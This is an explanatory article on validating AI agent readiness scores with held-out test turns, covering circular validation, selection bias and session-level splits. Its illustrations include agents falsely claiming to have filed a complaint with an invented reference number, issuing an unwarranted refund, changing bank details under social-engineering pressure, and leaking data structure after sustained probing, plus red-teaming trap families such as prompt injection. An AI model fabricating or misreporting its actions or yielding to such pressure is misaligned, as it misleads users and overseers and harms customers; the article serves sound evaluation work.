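# Why an AI Agent's Readiness Score Should Be Computed on One Set of Test Turns and Checked on Another

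## What a readiness score claims and how the claim can be tested

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can look up records, file requests or change database entries as well as write text. Companies use agents for customer support, patient intake, coding and other work in which mistakes can do harm. Before releasing an agent, a team usually tests it by having a person, or more often another program, play the user, try to provoke errors and record what happens. A *readiness score* summarizes the results as a number, which the team treats as a sign of whether the agent is fit to deploy.

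A team uses a readiness score to predict how an agent will behave with new users. The prediction can be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare it with results obtained independently of the score. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that independence. If the failures that confirm a score come from the same test conversations used to compute it, the agreement is very little evidence that the prediction is right.

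### One session with an agent

Suppose an electricity company wants to release an agent that answers questions about bills. The agent can read a customer's account, file a complaint and issue a refund. A testing program simulates a customer whose bill has doubled. The simulated customer asks why, and the agent reads the account and explains correctly. The customer then blames a faulty meter and asks the agent to file a complaint, and the agent says it will. When the customer asks for the reference number, the agent says it filed the complaint at 14:10 under number 88213, but the log of tool calls contains no complaint. The customer then cites that number as proof that the company has accepted the fault and demands a refund, and the agent issues it.

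A *turn* is one message from the tester and the agent's response to it, including any tool calls, so this conversation has four. Together they form a *session*, which is one continuous conversation or task run whose turns depend on each other. For example, the refund in the fourth turn could not have happened as it did without the invented number in the third. A *trap* is a test scenario built to provoke one kind of failure, which in this case is the agent claiming to have done something it never did.

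Although the session is made up, the failure is real. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) presents an open-source testing system of the same name and describes a medical triage agent that was asked for a case number and the time of a note. The agent answered "Escalation placed and clinical note added" without having called either tool. The system includes eleven *trap families*, groups of traps that apply the same kind of pressure, such as baiting the agent into fabricating citations, injecting instructions or trying to make it misuse a tool.

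The electricity company is testing a *configuration*, which is the complete agent as tested, including its model, instructions, tools, documents and safeguards. Changing any of these produces a different configuration, with its own failures. The same model might well have passed if its instructions had included one more line forbidding it to state any reference number that a tool had not returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the thing under evaluation in nearly the same way, as the model and the software that runs it.

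A *judge*, which may be a model, a program or a person, also has to decide that the third turn was a failure. A short program can catch the missing complaint by comparing the agent's claim with the log. Judging whether the explanation of the bill was misleading is harder, and teams mostly leave such questions to a model. The choice of judge can change the score substantially. When Bousetouane used a small local model to run the testing system, a customer-support agent got a median score of 9.0 out of 10, compared with 6.6 when a large model had the same role.

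### From turns to a number

The simplest score is the share of turns the agent passed. By default, ProofAgent Harness instead uses three model judges to grade the finished transcript from 0 to 10 on metrics such as safety and task success. It then takes the median grade for each metric, and the final score is the unweighted mean of those medians.

Both scores work like averages, so good results can offset bad ones. If the billing agent passes 39 turns out of 40, its pass rate is 97.5%, even if it read out another customer's bank details in the failed turn. The usual remedy is a *hard block*, a rule that stops a release after one critical finding, whatever the average score.

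Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, published in March 2026, combines the two. The system tests applications that route support tickets or answer questions from retrieved documents. It takes up to six measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

R = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where mᵢ is a measurement, wᵢ its weight, and the sums run over whichever measurements a test run produced. The weights depend on what the team cares about most:

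| Priority | Task success | Policy compliance | Faithfulness to documents | Retrieval | Cost | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Risk | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Response time | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A system with full marks on five measurements and zero for policy compliance would still score 0.75 under the risk weights and 0.85 under the response-time weights. Because the weights alone do not prevent such high scores, Maiorano also makes policy compliance a hard gate, so a run with violations cannot pass however high R is.

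Maiorano did not compare R with any separate outcome, so the paper does not show whether a higher R means fewer failures later. Nor did Maiorano have people check the automatic judgments. Maiorano did test the gates with two deliberately worse prompts, one without key safety constraints and one that skewed the routing of tickets. Each prompt was run on 60 tickets from each of two collections, and the gates rejected all four runs. In the runs without the safety constraints, the share of responses that complied with policy fell by 0.97 and 0.93. This was worth checking because a gate that missed drops that large would be useless, but the result does not bear on the ordinary case of two systems that nobody has deliberately made worse.

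The same paper includes such a case. On a set of finance questions, under the response-time weights, gpt-4.1-mini has a much higher R (0.808) than the newer gpt-5.2 (0.710). This is partly because gpt-5.2 responds more slowly and partly because its measured faithfulness is 0.387, against 0.777 for gpt-4.1-mini. Maiorano suspects that gpt-5.2 paraphrases its documents more freely and that the metric penalizes paraphrase. R would be the same whether the low faithfulness score partly reflects style or the model is giving answers that its documents do not support, so only evidence from outside R could show which explanation is right.

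### Prediction as the test of a score

Psychologists faced this problem with aptitude tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe an already familiar procedure in which the investigator gives the test, obtains "an independent criterion measure on the same subjects", and computes the correlation between the two. The criterion is what the investigator wants to know about. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. The correlation is evidence of predictive validity if the investigator obtains the criterion some time after the test, and of concurrent validity if the two come at about the same time. A readiness score has *criterion validity*, which covers both kinds, to the extent that it predicts an outcome measured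 independently of the score.

The natural criterion for an agent is its conduct in service. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, defines predictive validity as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. Before release, the team has no deployment to observe, so the usual substitute is a second batch of tests. The *development set* consists of the turns that a team uses to compute, tune or choose the score. The *exam set* consists of separate turns that the team did not see while building the score. It serves only to record the *outcome*, which is whatever the score, called the *predictor*, should predict. (Anthropic uses "outcome" differently, for the final state of the agent's environment, such as whether a booking exists in the database.) The electricity company might compute its score from 40 turns, run 20 more with other traps, and record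 FAIL if the agent commits any critical error or more than two ordinary ones in those 20, and PASS otherwise.

An exam set is a weaker criterion than real service. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. In their example, someone uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion for whether patients who count the dots in a drawing test are compulsively rigid. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient "rigid" and, when asked why, mentions that the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. An exam made of traps is likewise one more sample of behavior under test, so agreement with it mainly shows that two samples agree.

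A readiness score can fail when it is checked on turns that were not used to compute it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should rank agents by how well their results carry over to new conditions. It cites a contest with 149 teams that had both a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 for the planning track and −0.13 for the execution track. The execution figure is based on only 13 entries, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, and the paper rightly treats it as no more than suggestive. The planning result is firmer. It shows that a score can rank agents reasonably well and still be much too high, since the hidden scores were on average 11.3 points lower than the public ones.

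### Counting pairs

When the outcome is PASS or FAIL, a common measure of how well a score orders agents is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It can be computed without drawing the curve, by comparing every failing configuration with every passing one. Each pair counts 1 if the failing configuration has the worse score, one half if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average over all pairs.

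Take five agents with scores out of 100, where higher is better. Two failed their exam, with scores of 52 and 74. Three passed, with 70, 74 and 91. That makes six pairs:

| | Passed, score 70 | Passed, score 74 | Passed, score 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, score 52 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed, score 74 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 4.5, and dividing by 6 gives 0.75. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the equivalence to radiologists, for whom each pair is one abnormal and one normal image. In their example, a reader rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans, which makes 2,958 pairs, and the AUC was 0.893. A score that carries no information has an AUC of about 0.5, and a score that puts every failing case below every passing case has an AUC of 1.

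The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It would still be 0.75 if all five agents had scored 30 points lower, so it can't be used to decide what score to require for release or to estimate how often an agent with a score of 80 will fail. With so few agents, a small change in one score can also change the AUC a lot. If the second failing agent had scored 69 instead of 74, the AUC would have been a perfect 1.

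### Validating a score and qualifying an agent

An AUC describes a score, but the electricity company is asking about an agent. The two are easy to confuse because both require held-out turns, which are turns not used during development.

To *validate* a readiness score is to test whether it distinguishes configurations that pass from those that fail. Each configuration contributes one score and one outcome, and the outcome comes from the held-out turns. Validation therefore takes many configurations, some that pass and some that fail, because the test compares pairs made up of one of each. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tested a score called the ProofAgent Index this way, using twelve configurations.

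*Qualifying* an agent means finding out whether one particular configuration is good enough to release. The held-out turns measure how often that configuration succeeds on cases that nobody used to adjust it. For example, *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests each agent on held-out cases with its rules for human review already frozen. The result is a success rate with a margin of error, and it would mean the same if no readiness score existed. So if a team splits its turns and its one agent gets a high readiness score and then passes on the held-out turns, the team has learned something about the agent. But it has only one data point about the score, which is too few to show whether higher scores go with higher success rates.

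Once a team has validated its readiness score, it can use all its test turns to compute the score for a routine release decision. The validation study has already established how the score relates to failure, so holding back a third of the turns would only make a new configuration's score noisier. Similarly, once a hospital laboratory has compared a blood test with biopsies in a study, it gives later patients the blood test alone.

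This holds only while the reading resembles those in the study. It must use the same formula, judge and kinds of traps, and the new agent should not be wildly different from the agents studied. The developers must not have fixed the agent using the turns in the reading, since the score would then mostly measure those fixes. Hard blocks also need care, because more turns give them more chances to fire. If an agent commits a critical error in 2% of turns, and the errors are independent, a block on any such error stops it about 45% of the time in 30 turns and about 55% of the time in 40.

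In Microsoft's guidance on reading agent test scores, a team makes a routine release decision by comparing the pass rate for each area of risk with a threshold, then choosing to block, iterate, deploy with documented limits, or deploy. For a customer-facing agent of medium risk, the sample thresholds block a release below 95% on safety and below 80% on factual accuracy. Microsoft advises against relying on a single universal score and offers these figures as starting points for each team to calibrate, for example with a validation study. A team that has no such study, and perhaps only one agent, can still decide whether that agent is ready by testing it directly on fresh turns, which often takes less work.

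## Why a score checked on its own turns confirms itself

An agent that fails 20% of turns in the long run averages five failures per 25 turns, but in any one set of 25 it may fail two or nine, depending on which traps the tester used and on the randomness in the model's answers. A score computed from those 25 turns therefore reflects luck as well as quality. If the team checks the score on the same turns, the same luck affects both the score and the result it is checked against, so the score appears to predict well. Fresh turns avoid this because there is no particular reason for an agent's luck to repeat.

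*Circular validation* means confirming a score with evidence that helped produce it. Neuroscientists call the general mistake circular analysis or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes it as recycling the same data, first to decide what to test and then to test it. With agents it happens in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. The score and the outcome can share noise because both are computed from some of the same turns. Or the team can select the prompt, agent or formula that looked best on some turns and then report its result on those turns.

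### Shared noise

Suppose a team tests many agents that are all equally good. Each agent fails any turn with the same probability p, independently of the other turns. (Independence usually does not hold for turns from the same session.) For each agent, the score is the share of failures in n turns, the outcome is the share of failures in m turns, and k turns are in both sets. Since the agents do not differ, the score cannot predict anything, and a sound check should give a correlation of zero on average.

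The correlation is the covariance of the score and the outcome divided by the product of their standard deviations. Write σ² for the variance of a single turn's result, which is p(1 − p). The score averages n independent results, so its variance is σ²/n, and the variance of the outcome is σ²/m. For the covariance, pair every turn in the score with every turn in the outcome. Two different turns contribute nothing, because they are independent. A turn paired with itself contributes σ², and there are k such pairs. Each turn has weight 1/n in the score and 1/m in the outcome, so the covariance is kσ²/(nm), and

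correlation = [kσ²/(nm)] / √[(σ²/n)(σ²/m)] = k/√(nm).

The σ² cancels, so the result is the same whether the agents fail 2% of turns or 40%.

In the study of the ProofAgent Index, Bousetouane computed each configuration's score from 25 turns and its outcome from 10 others with different traps. With sets of that size, equally good agents would give these correlations:

| Exam turns also used in the score | Expected correlation |
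|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 |

Bousetouane writes that the separation prevents "direct circular validation", and as far as shared turns are concerned it does, since k is zero.

The AUC is inflated just as badly. If every agent has a 20% chance of failing each turn, there are no real differences between agents for the score to predict. Say an agent is recorded as FAIL when it fails more than two of the ten exam turns. The expected AUC is 0.5 on separate turns, but it rises to about 0.82, which many teams would be pleased with, if the ten exam turns are among the 25 in the score.

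The problem remains even when agents really differ. Suppose their long-run failure rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. These differences contribute 0.010 to the covariance, and ten shared turns add another 0.006. The product of the standard deviations is 0.020 either way, so the correlation is 0.50 on separate turns and 0.80 on reused ones. A worthless score checked on its own turns therefore has a higher correlation (0.63) than a useful score checked on separate turns (0.50).

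Geneticists have published a more general version of the formula, because large genetic studies often recruit some of the same people. A genome-wide association study tests many genetic variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. Two such studies give each variant two results, much as an agent gets a score and an outcome, and the people in both studies correspond to shared turns. For two traits measured on a continuous scale, *A correction for sample overlap in genome-wide association studies* (LeBlanc, Zuber and colleagues, 2018) derives a correlation of k/√(nm) times the correlation between the two traits.

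The extra factor matters for agents too, because a team may grade the same turn in two ways. The score might use helpfulness grades, while the outcome records critical errors. If the two grades correlate at 0.5 within a turn, ten shared turns produce a correlation of 0.32 between score and outcome, instead of 0.63. Regrading the same transcripts with a second judge or a new rubric therefore reduces the circularity, but removes it only if the two sets of grades are unrelated.

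LeBlanc and colleagues also simulated 100,000 variants, none of which had an effect, and used the results of one study to guide the search for effects in the other. The search found nothing when the studies had no people in common, but it produced an average of 245 findings, all of them false, when they did. Correcting for the overlap brought the number back to zero. Shared noise is easy to miss because each set of results can look normal on its own. In one of these simulations, each study's p-values had the spread expected when there is no effect, and the false pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the two studies.

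### Choosing the best of many

Now suppose a team writes 20 prompts for a single agent. The prompts are equally good, and the agent fails 20% of turns with any of them. The team tests each prompt on 25 turns and keeps the one with the fewest failures.

The best prompt has at least j failures only if all 20 prompts do. The probability that a single prompt has at least one failure is 0.996, at least two 0.973, at least three 0.902 and at least four 0.766. Raising these to the 20th power gives 0.927, 0.574, 0.126 and 0.005 for the best prompt, and the later terms are negligible. Their sum is the best prompt's expected number of failures, about 1.6 in 25 turns, or 6.5%. On 25 new turns, the same prompt should fail about five times.

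The gap between the winner's measured and true failure rates depends on how many prompts the team tries and how many turns it tests each one on. The best of five prompts would show a failure rate of about 11%, and the best of 100 about 3%. With 250 turns per prompt, the best of 20 would show about 15%, which is much closer to its true rate. The team can keep the winner, since it is as good as any other prompt, but reporting 6.5% as its failure rate would be a mistake.

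Prompts usually do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. If K candidates take the same fresh test, the winner's result is too good by about

(1 − h) × S × κ,

where S is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured results, h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16). In the example of 20 equal prompts h is zero, so the whole lead is luck. If real differences and noise contribute equally, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real.

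Hu and Tang then measured the effect in systems that improve themselves. Small language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a version if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. They then scored the final instructions on 600 items that this process had never used. When the fixed set had 16 items, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

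They found the same thing in GEPA, a widely known program that rewrites instructions after reading an agent's or model's failures and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. With 16 validation items, the gains over the starting instruction were as follows, in percentage points:

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on 600 unused items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
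| Sorting bank customers' requests | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics problems | 6.2 | −0.9 |

The first row shows a real improvement reported at twice its size, and the other two show almost no improvement. With 256 validation items, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. None of these tasks involved an agent using tools. An agent's behavior usually varies more between runs, and by Hu and Tang's formula, more noise with the same real differences between candidates means a larger overstatement.

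A team can also choose which measurements go into a score. In *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016) show how much this choice can inflate test accuracy. They generated 160 artificial cases, 80 in each of two classes, each with 20,000 random numbers as features. The numbers were unrelated to the classes, so no method could do better than 50% in the long run. They then trained a classifier on the features whose averages differed most between the classes. Its test accuracy was 91% when they chose those features using all 160 cases, but between 45% and 56% when they used only the training cases. They calculated that any accuracy above 62.5% would have counted as significant at the 1% level.

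The 91% was a test accuracy, so dividing the cases for training and testing had not helped. The researchers had looked at the test cases when choosing the features, so the features already carried information about those cases. A team makes the same mistake if it starts with 200 possible measurements of its agents, keeps the dozen that best separate the agents that passed the exam from those that failed, and only then divides its data. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues cite a review that found this mistake in at least 42% of the brain-imaging studies that leading journals published in 2008.

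Fitting a score's weights has a similar effect because it amounts to choosing among a very large number of formulas. Geneticists build polygenic risk scores by estimating the small effects of many variants in one group of people, adding them up, and testing the total on another group. In *EraSOR*, Choi, Mak and colleagues (2023) simulated overlap between the two groups and found that even a minimal amount can inflate the results substantially. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, *Overestimated prediction using polygenic prediction derived from summary statistics*, the bias grew steadily as the researchers replaced more of the test subjects with people from the group used to build the score.

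Selection can also make a useless repair look effective. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe researchers who divide neurons into quiet and active ones, apply a treatment, and find that the quiet ones have become more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because an extreme measurement is partly luck and the next one tends to be less extreme. Similarly, a team may edit its agent's prompt and rerun only the turns the agent failed. If the agent had a 20% chance of failing each of those turns, it will pass about 80% of them on the rerun even if the edit did nothing. Rerunning the old prompt on the same turns would show how many pass without the edit.

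### A formula fixed in advance

Some teams argue that they don't need to hold out any test turns because they chose their score's formula before running the tests and so have nothing to tune.

Using a fixed formula keeps a team from tuning it to fit the outcome, but has no effect on shared noise. The derivation of k/√(nm) involved no tuning, and its score was the share of failed turns. Equally good agents still produced a correlation of 0.63.

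Psychologists face the same problem when they shorten an intelligence test. To check whether two or four subtests can replace the full scale, they often give people the whole test once and compute both scores from that sitting. A lucky guess in one of the chosen subtests then raises both scores. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* notes that this shared measurement error artificially increases the correlation between the short and full forms, and applies a correction that accounts for the short form's reliability. The correlation is inflated because both scores come from the same sitting, whatever formula combines the subtests.

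A fixed formula doesn't rule out selection either, because the team may still choose the agent. In the 20-prompt example, the team never changed its formula, yet the winner's failure rate was wrong by more than 13 points.

The reply is correct if a team is qualifying one agent rather than validating a score, and nobody has used the turns to adjust or choose that agent. The agent's failure rate over all 35 turns is then an unbiased estimate.

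### When the same data can serve twice

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) argue in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that researchers can sometimes validly use the same data more than once, although methodologists sometimes state the rule against double dipping as a law that forbids it. Their simplest counterexample is the t-test, which compares a sample's mean with a fixed value. The test uses the sample to compute the mean and again to estimate the standard deviation. The second use changes the distribution of the test statistic, but statisticians know the new distribution, so the test is valid.

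They also consider a researcher who looks at the sample means of two groups before deciding whether to run a test. The researcher tests whether the first group has the higher mean only if its sample mean is higher. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the usual threshold is 1.645 standard errors. If the groups are really equal, half of all samples lead to a test, and 10% of those tests give a false positive. Raising the threshold to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5%. Devezer and colleagues conclude that an inference remains valid if the calculation properly accounts for how the researcher used the data beforehand.

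This is statistically correct, so a team can sometimes correct for reusing turns without splitting them. But the calculation requires the team to write down what it looked at and what it would have done if the results had been different. A team can do that for a rule such as "test only if the first mean is higher", but it is close to impossible for an engineer who has changed the agent's instructions five times while reading 40 transcripts.

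A team that looks at the data but changes nothing as a result needs no correction. Selection needs none either if the choice would be independent of the result when there is no real effect, which is the condition Makin and Orban de Xivry give for selective analysis. A team may therefore drop a trap from every agent's results because a simulated tool crashed, as long as the crashes were unrelated to how well the agents were doing. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, study a less obvious case from brain recording, in which researchers choose the time window to analyze from an average over all the experimental conditions. Similarly, a team could pick trap families by how often agents fail them overall, without looking at which agents passed the exam. This largely avoids selection bias, but the score and the outcome will still share noise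 if they have turns in common.

A team can correct for shared noise when it knows the overlap and both numbers are plain averages of independent turns. In the earlier example with real differences between agents, subtracting the 0.006 that the shared turns added to the covariance brings the correlation down from 0.80 to the correct 0.50. Readiness scores rarely meet these conditions. A hard block makes the outcome depend on a single turn, and the turns in a session affect each other. The team also has to estimate the variance, which is difficult with a dozen agents. Choi and colleagues suggest their own correction for studies with more than 1,000 people in the test group.

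Selection is harder to correct. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for a team that has finished tuning and has a fixed shortlist of prompts. The method randomly splits test questions that the tuning never used into two halves, using one half to decide how much weight each prompt receives and the other to grade the prompts. It does this ten times and averages the results. The researchers tested it in 176 cases, which combined mathematics and law questions with eleven models, two tuning programs and four budgets. The common practice of quoting the best prompt's score on all the questions gave scores that were, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning program. It was also wrong about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 67 cases, compared with 9 for the new method.

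The comparison favors the new method because the reference value uses the same weights as the method. These weights are nearly equal, since a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about a tenth more weight than one with 30%. The method therefore estimates something close to the average quality of the shortlist. A team that releases only its best prompt needs to know the quality of that prompt instead, and some of the 1 to 3 points may be a real advantage of that prompt over the rest.

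Hu and Tang compared correcting the reported gain using the reused items with measuring it on a small set of unused ones. The correction shrank each reported gain by an estimate of how much of it was luck. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, this removed most of the average error but left errors of between −8.5 and +5.8 points in particular settings. For the second method, they scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used, which took a tenth of the loop's budget for evaluating candidates. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Because 64 items is a small sample, the remaining error was still about as large as a typical gain. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

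## Whether to split by turn, by session or by kind of attack

Most of the calculations so far assumed that turns pass or fail independently of each other. Turns from the same conversation do not, and turns from different conversations may still use the same trap. A team that sets turns aside for an exam therefore has to decide which turns to keep together. It should never split a conversation, and what else it keeps together depends on what it wants to claim about its agent.

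### Why a session stays whole

ProofAgent Harness is designed to create this dependence. As Bousetouane describes it, a planner program works out the agent's field from its role and business purpose, picks suitable traps and writes an ordered plan. The plan gives each turn an aim, a trap family, a metric to test and a form of pressure, and later turns can exploit earlier concessions, hedges or incomplete refusals. A conductor program then writes each message from the planned turn and the transcript so far, so the wording of turn 9 depends on what the agent said in turns 1 to 8.

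Suppose the harness tests the electricity company's agent in a ten-turn session. The tester plays a customer's son and begins with two questions about his mother's tariff. In turn 3 he asks whether relatives can ever act on an account. The agent should say that it needs the account holder's permission, but it says it can make exceptions in an emergency. Turns 4 to 8 are about meter readings and payment dates, and the agent handles them well. In turn 9 the son writes that his mother is in hospital, reminds the agent of the exception and asks it to send her refund to his bank account. The agent changes the bank details. In turn 10 he asks how to submit a meter reading, and the agent explains correctly.

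The judge marks turns 3 and 9 as failures, and the mistake in turn 3 led to the one in turn 9. The team shuffles the turns, putting 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10 in the development set and 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 in the exam set. No turn is in both sets, but turn 3 lowers the score and turn 9 worsens the exam result. The score seems to have predicted a failure, but the mistake in turn 3 affected both numbers.

Suppose all agents are equally good and each makes the concession 30% of the time. An agent fails turn 9 with probability 80% if it made the concession and 10% if it did not, and it fails each of the other eight turns 10% of the time, independently. The covariance between the two halves is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.147, and the variances of the two failure counts are 0.570 and 0.574, so the correlation is 0.26, when it should be zero for equally good agents. Shuffling the turns of this one session therefore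 inflates the correlation nearly as much as sharing five of ten exam turns with a 25-turn score, which produced a correlation of 0.32.

Grading also links turns in the same session, because the harness's judges grade the finished transcript. A judge who has seen the refund go to the wrong account may mark turn 3 more harshly than one who stopped reading at that turn. Each grade also covers the whole session, so it can't be split between two sets.

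Some failures appear only after many turns of pressure. In one of Bousetouane's examples, a code-writing agent spent the earlier turns of a session resisting direct attempts to extract protected information. In turn 25 the tester asked for the structure of the data ("The shape, not the values"), and the agent supplied all of it. Shuffling individual turns before splitting them could put turn 25 in one set and most of the turns that led up to it in the other.

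All the turns of a session should therefore go to the same side of the split. For the same reason, 40 turns from four sessions provide less evidence than 40 independent turns would.

### Patients and their records

Medical researchers have made the same mistake with data from phones and wearable sensors, which can produce hundreds of records per person. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, describe two ways to divide such data. A *record-wise* split shuffles the records, so one person's records can end up in both the training set and the test set. A *subject-wise* split keeps each person's records together. After a record-wise split, a model can do well on the test just by recognizing people from the training set.

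*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people whose walking speed never varies. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor predictor of who is ill, and a program tested on people who are not in its training data is right about half the time. But if each person has ten records and the researchers shuffle them all before splitting them into training and test sets, the program is right every time, because a test record of exactly 0.4 meters per second, for example, matches the healthy person's records in the training data.

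They then tested both splits on real data from 30 people who carried a phone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking and using stairs. A program had to identify the activity from the phone's motion sensors. With a record-wise split, its error was about 2% regardless of how many people the data included. With a subject-wise split, the error was 27% for two people and 9% for 30, and it fell to about 7% when the program was trained on 29 people and tested on the remaining one. In a simulation, where the researchers could generate new people and measure the true error, the subject-wise estimate was close to the true error and the record-wise estimate was far too low.

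Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 published studies, 28 of which had split by record. Those 28 had a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for the studies that had split by person. The studies had different tasks, so the split may not account for the whole difference, but splitting by record also gave a lower error in the experiment on the phone data.

When a team splits test turns, a turn corresponds to a record and a session to a person. The comparison also explains why the same agent can appear in both sets when a team is qualifying it for release. Saeb and colleagues say the split should imitate the intended use. A program that will diagnose new patients should be tested on new patients, while one that will follow existing patients should be tested on their later records. The electricity company wants to know how this agent will behave in new conversations, so it has to test the same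 agent on new conversations.

To choose a split, it is useful to ask whether the program will already have data on the people it assesses. A medical label such as "diagnosis" is not enough to decide. Saeb and colleagues use a subject-wise split for diagnosis, whereas Wilimitis and Walsh suggest that a record-wise split might suit diagnosis at a single visit.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is a debate about the limits of this advice. Little, who reviewed the original study, argues that splitting by person does not remove confounding. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the ill ones, a program may be detecting age instead of illness, and it will do so just as well in people it has never seen. Readers may then trust the result because the researchers followed the recommended procedure.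 He also argues that if people differ a lot, leaving some out means training on one kind of data and testing on another, which can make the error look too high. He suggests trying both splits and treating a large discrepancy as a sign that the program is recognizing individuals.

Saeb and colleagues answer that new patients will be unfamiliar in practice too, so a test on unfamiliar people measures what a doctor needs to know. They point out that with a record-wise split, a program could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a patient's nose. Their argument seems right for any system meant for new people. But Little's point about confounding still holds, and it applies to agents. If every agent with careful instructions in a validation study also runs on the newest model, a score that only detects the model will predict the exam results well on any set of turns. The study needs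 some agents that don't fit this pattern, such as an old model with careful instructions. Bousetouane's twelve configurations include such agents, because the study combined each of its three models with both weak and strong instructions.

### Matching the exam to the claim

Once sessions are whole, the team still has to decide how different the exam's traps should be from the development traps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, worked out an answer for agent benchmarks. Their principle is that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out cases should differ from those its developers could see. They distinguish four levels:

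- An agent for one task under fixed conditions needs new examples of that task.
- An agent for one task under changing conditions needs changed conditions, such as a redesigned website.
- An agent for any task in a domain, such as web browsing, needs new tasks.
- A fully general agent needs new domains.

Only eight of the 33 agent benchmarks examined had a suitable held-out set or plans for one. Of the 18 meant to cover a whole domain, three did.

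Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. An agent called STeP led its public ranking with a score of 35.8%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for instance, the agent adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this makes sense for developers who want to automate tasks they know in advance. But a company choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites would learn little from the 35.8%, and the procedure would break if Reddit changed the format of its profile addresses. A random split of the 812 tasks would probably not have exposed the problem, since both halves would have contained tasks involving Reddit profiles.

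A team that tests with traps has a similar range of choices:

| New in the exam | What a good result supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings of the development traps | The agent resists these traps however the tester phrases them | Almost none |
| Traps from the same families | The agent resists other traps of the kinds its developers worked on | Enough traps in each family for both sets |
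| Whole families | The agent resists some kinds of pressure its developers never tested | Developers cannot find and fix these failures before the exam |
| Domains | The agent works in another field | New tools, documents and traps, and often new experts |

The same choices apply to validating a score, except that the claim is about how well the score predicts failures.

Passing new wordings of the same traps is very little evidence that an agent is ready. If the company adds an instruction never to state a reference number that no tool returned, the agent may pass every rewording of the invented-complaint trap and still invent a technician's name. Each trap in ProofAgent Harness is a text file with a description of the attack, sample messages and criteria for passing and failing, and the conductor composes fresh messages from it. A second run on the same traps therefore looks like a new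 test to anyone who reads only the transcripts.

New traps based on known kinds of attack suit most release decisions, because a company usually wants to know whether its agent will withstand the attacks it expects. Bousetouane does not say whether the new traps in the ProofAgent Index exam used new kinds of attack, so the result supports a claim about new traps but may not extend to new kinds of attack.

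Holding out whole families makes the result harder to interpret, for the reason Little gave. Suppose the agent fails 5% of turns in the known families and 15% in the new ones. Its developers may have fixed only what they saw, or the new families may be harder. To find out, the team can run the agent as it was before the fixes on both groups. If that version fails 20% of turns in each, the groups are about equally hard for it, and the fixes helped much less with the new kinds of attack. Even then, two held-out families are a small sample of the kinds of attack someone might invent.

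The electricity company doesn't need to hold out a domain, because it will use the agent only for bills. A vendor does need to if it developed a readiness score on customer-support agents and wants to sell it to hospitals. Varoquaux describes a similar test in brain imaging, where researchers left out all the data from some sites to see whether a diagnostic method would work elsewhere.

### Dividing the eleven families

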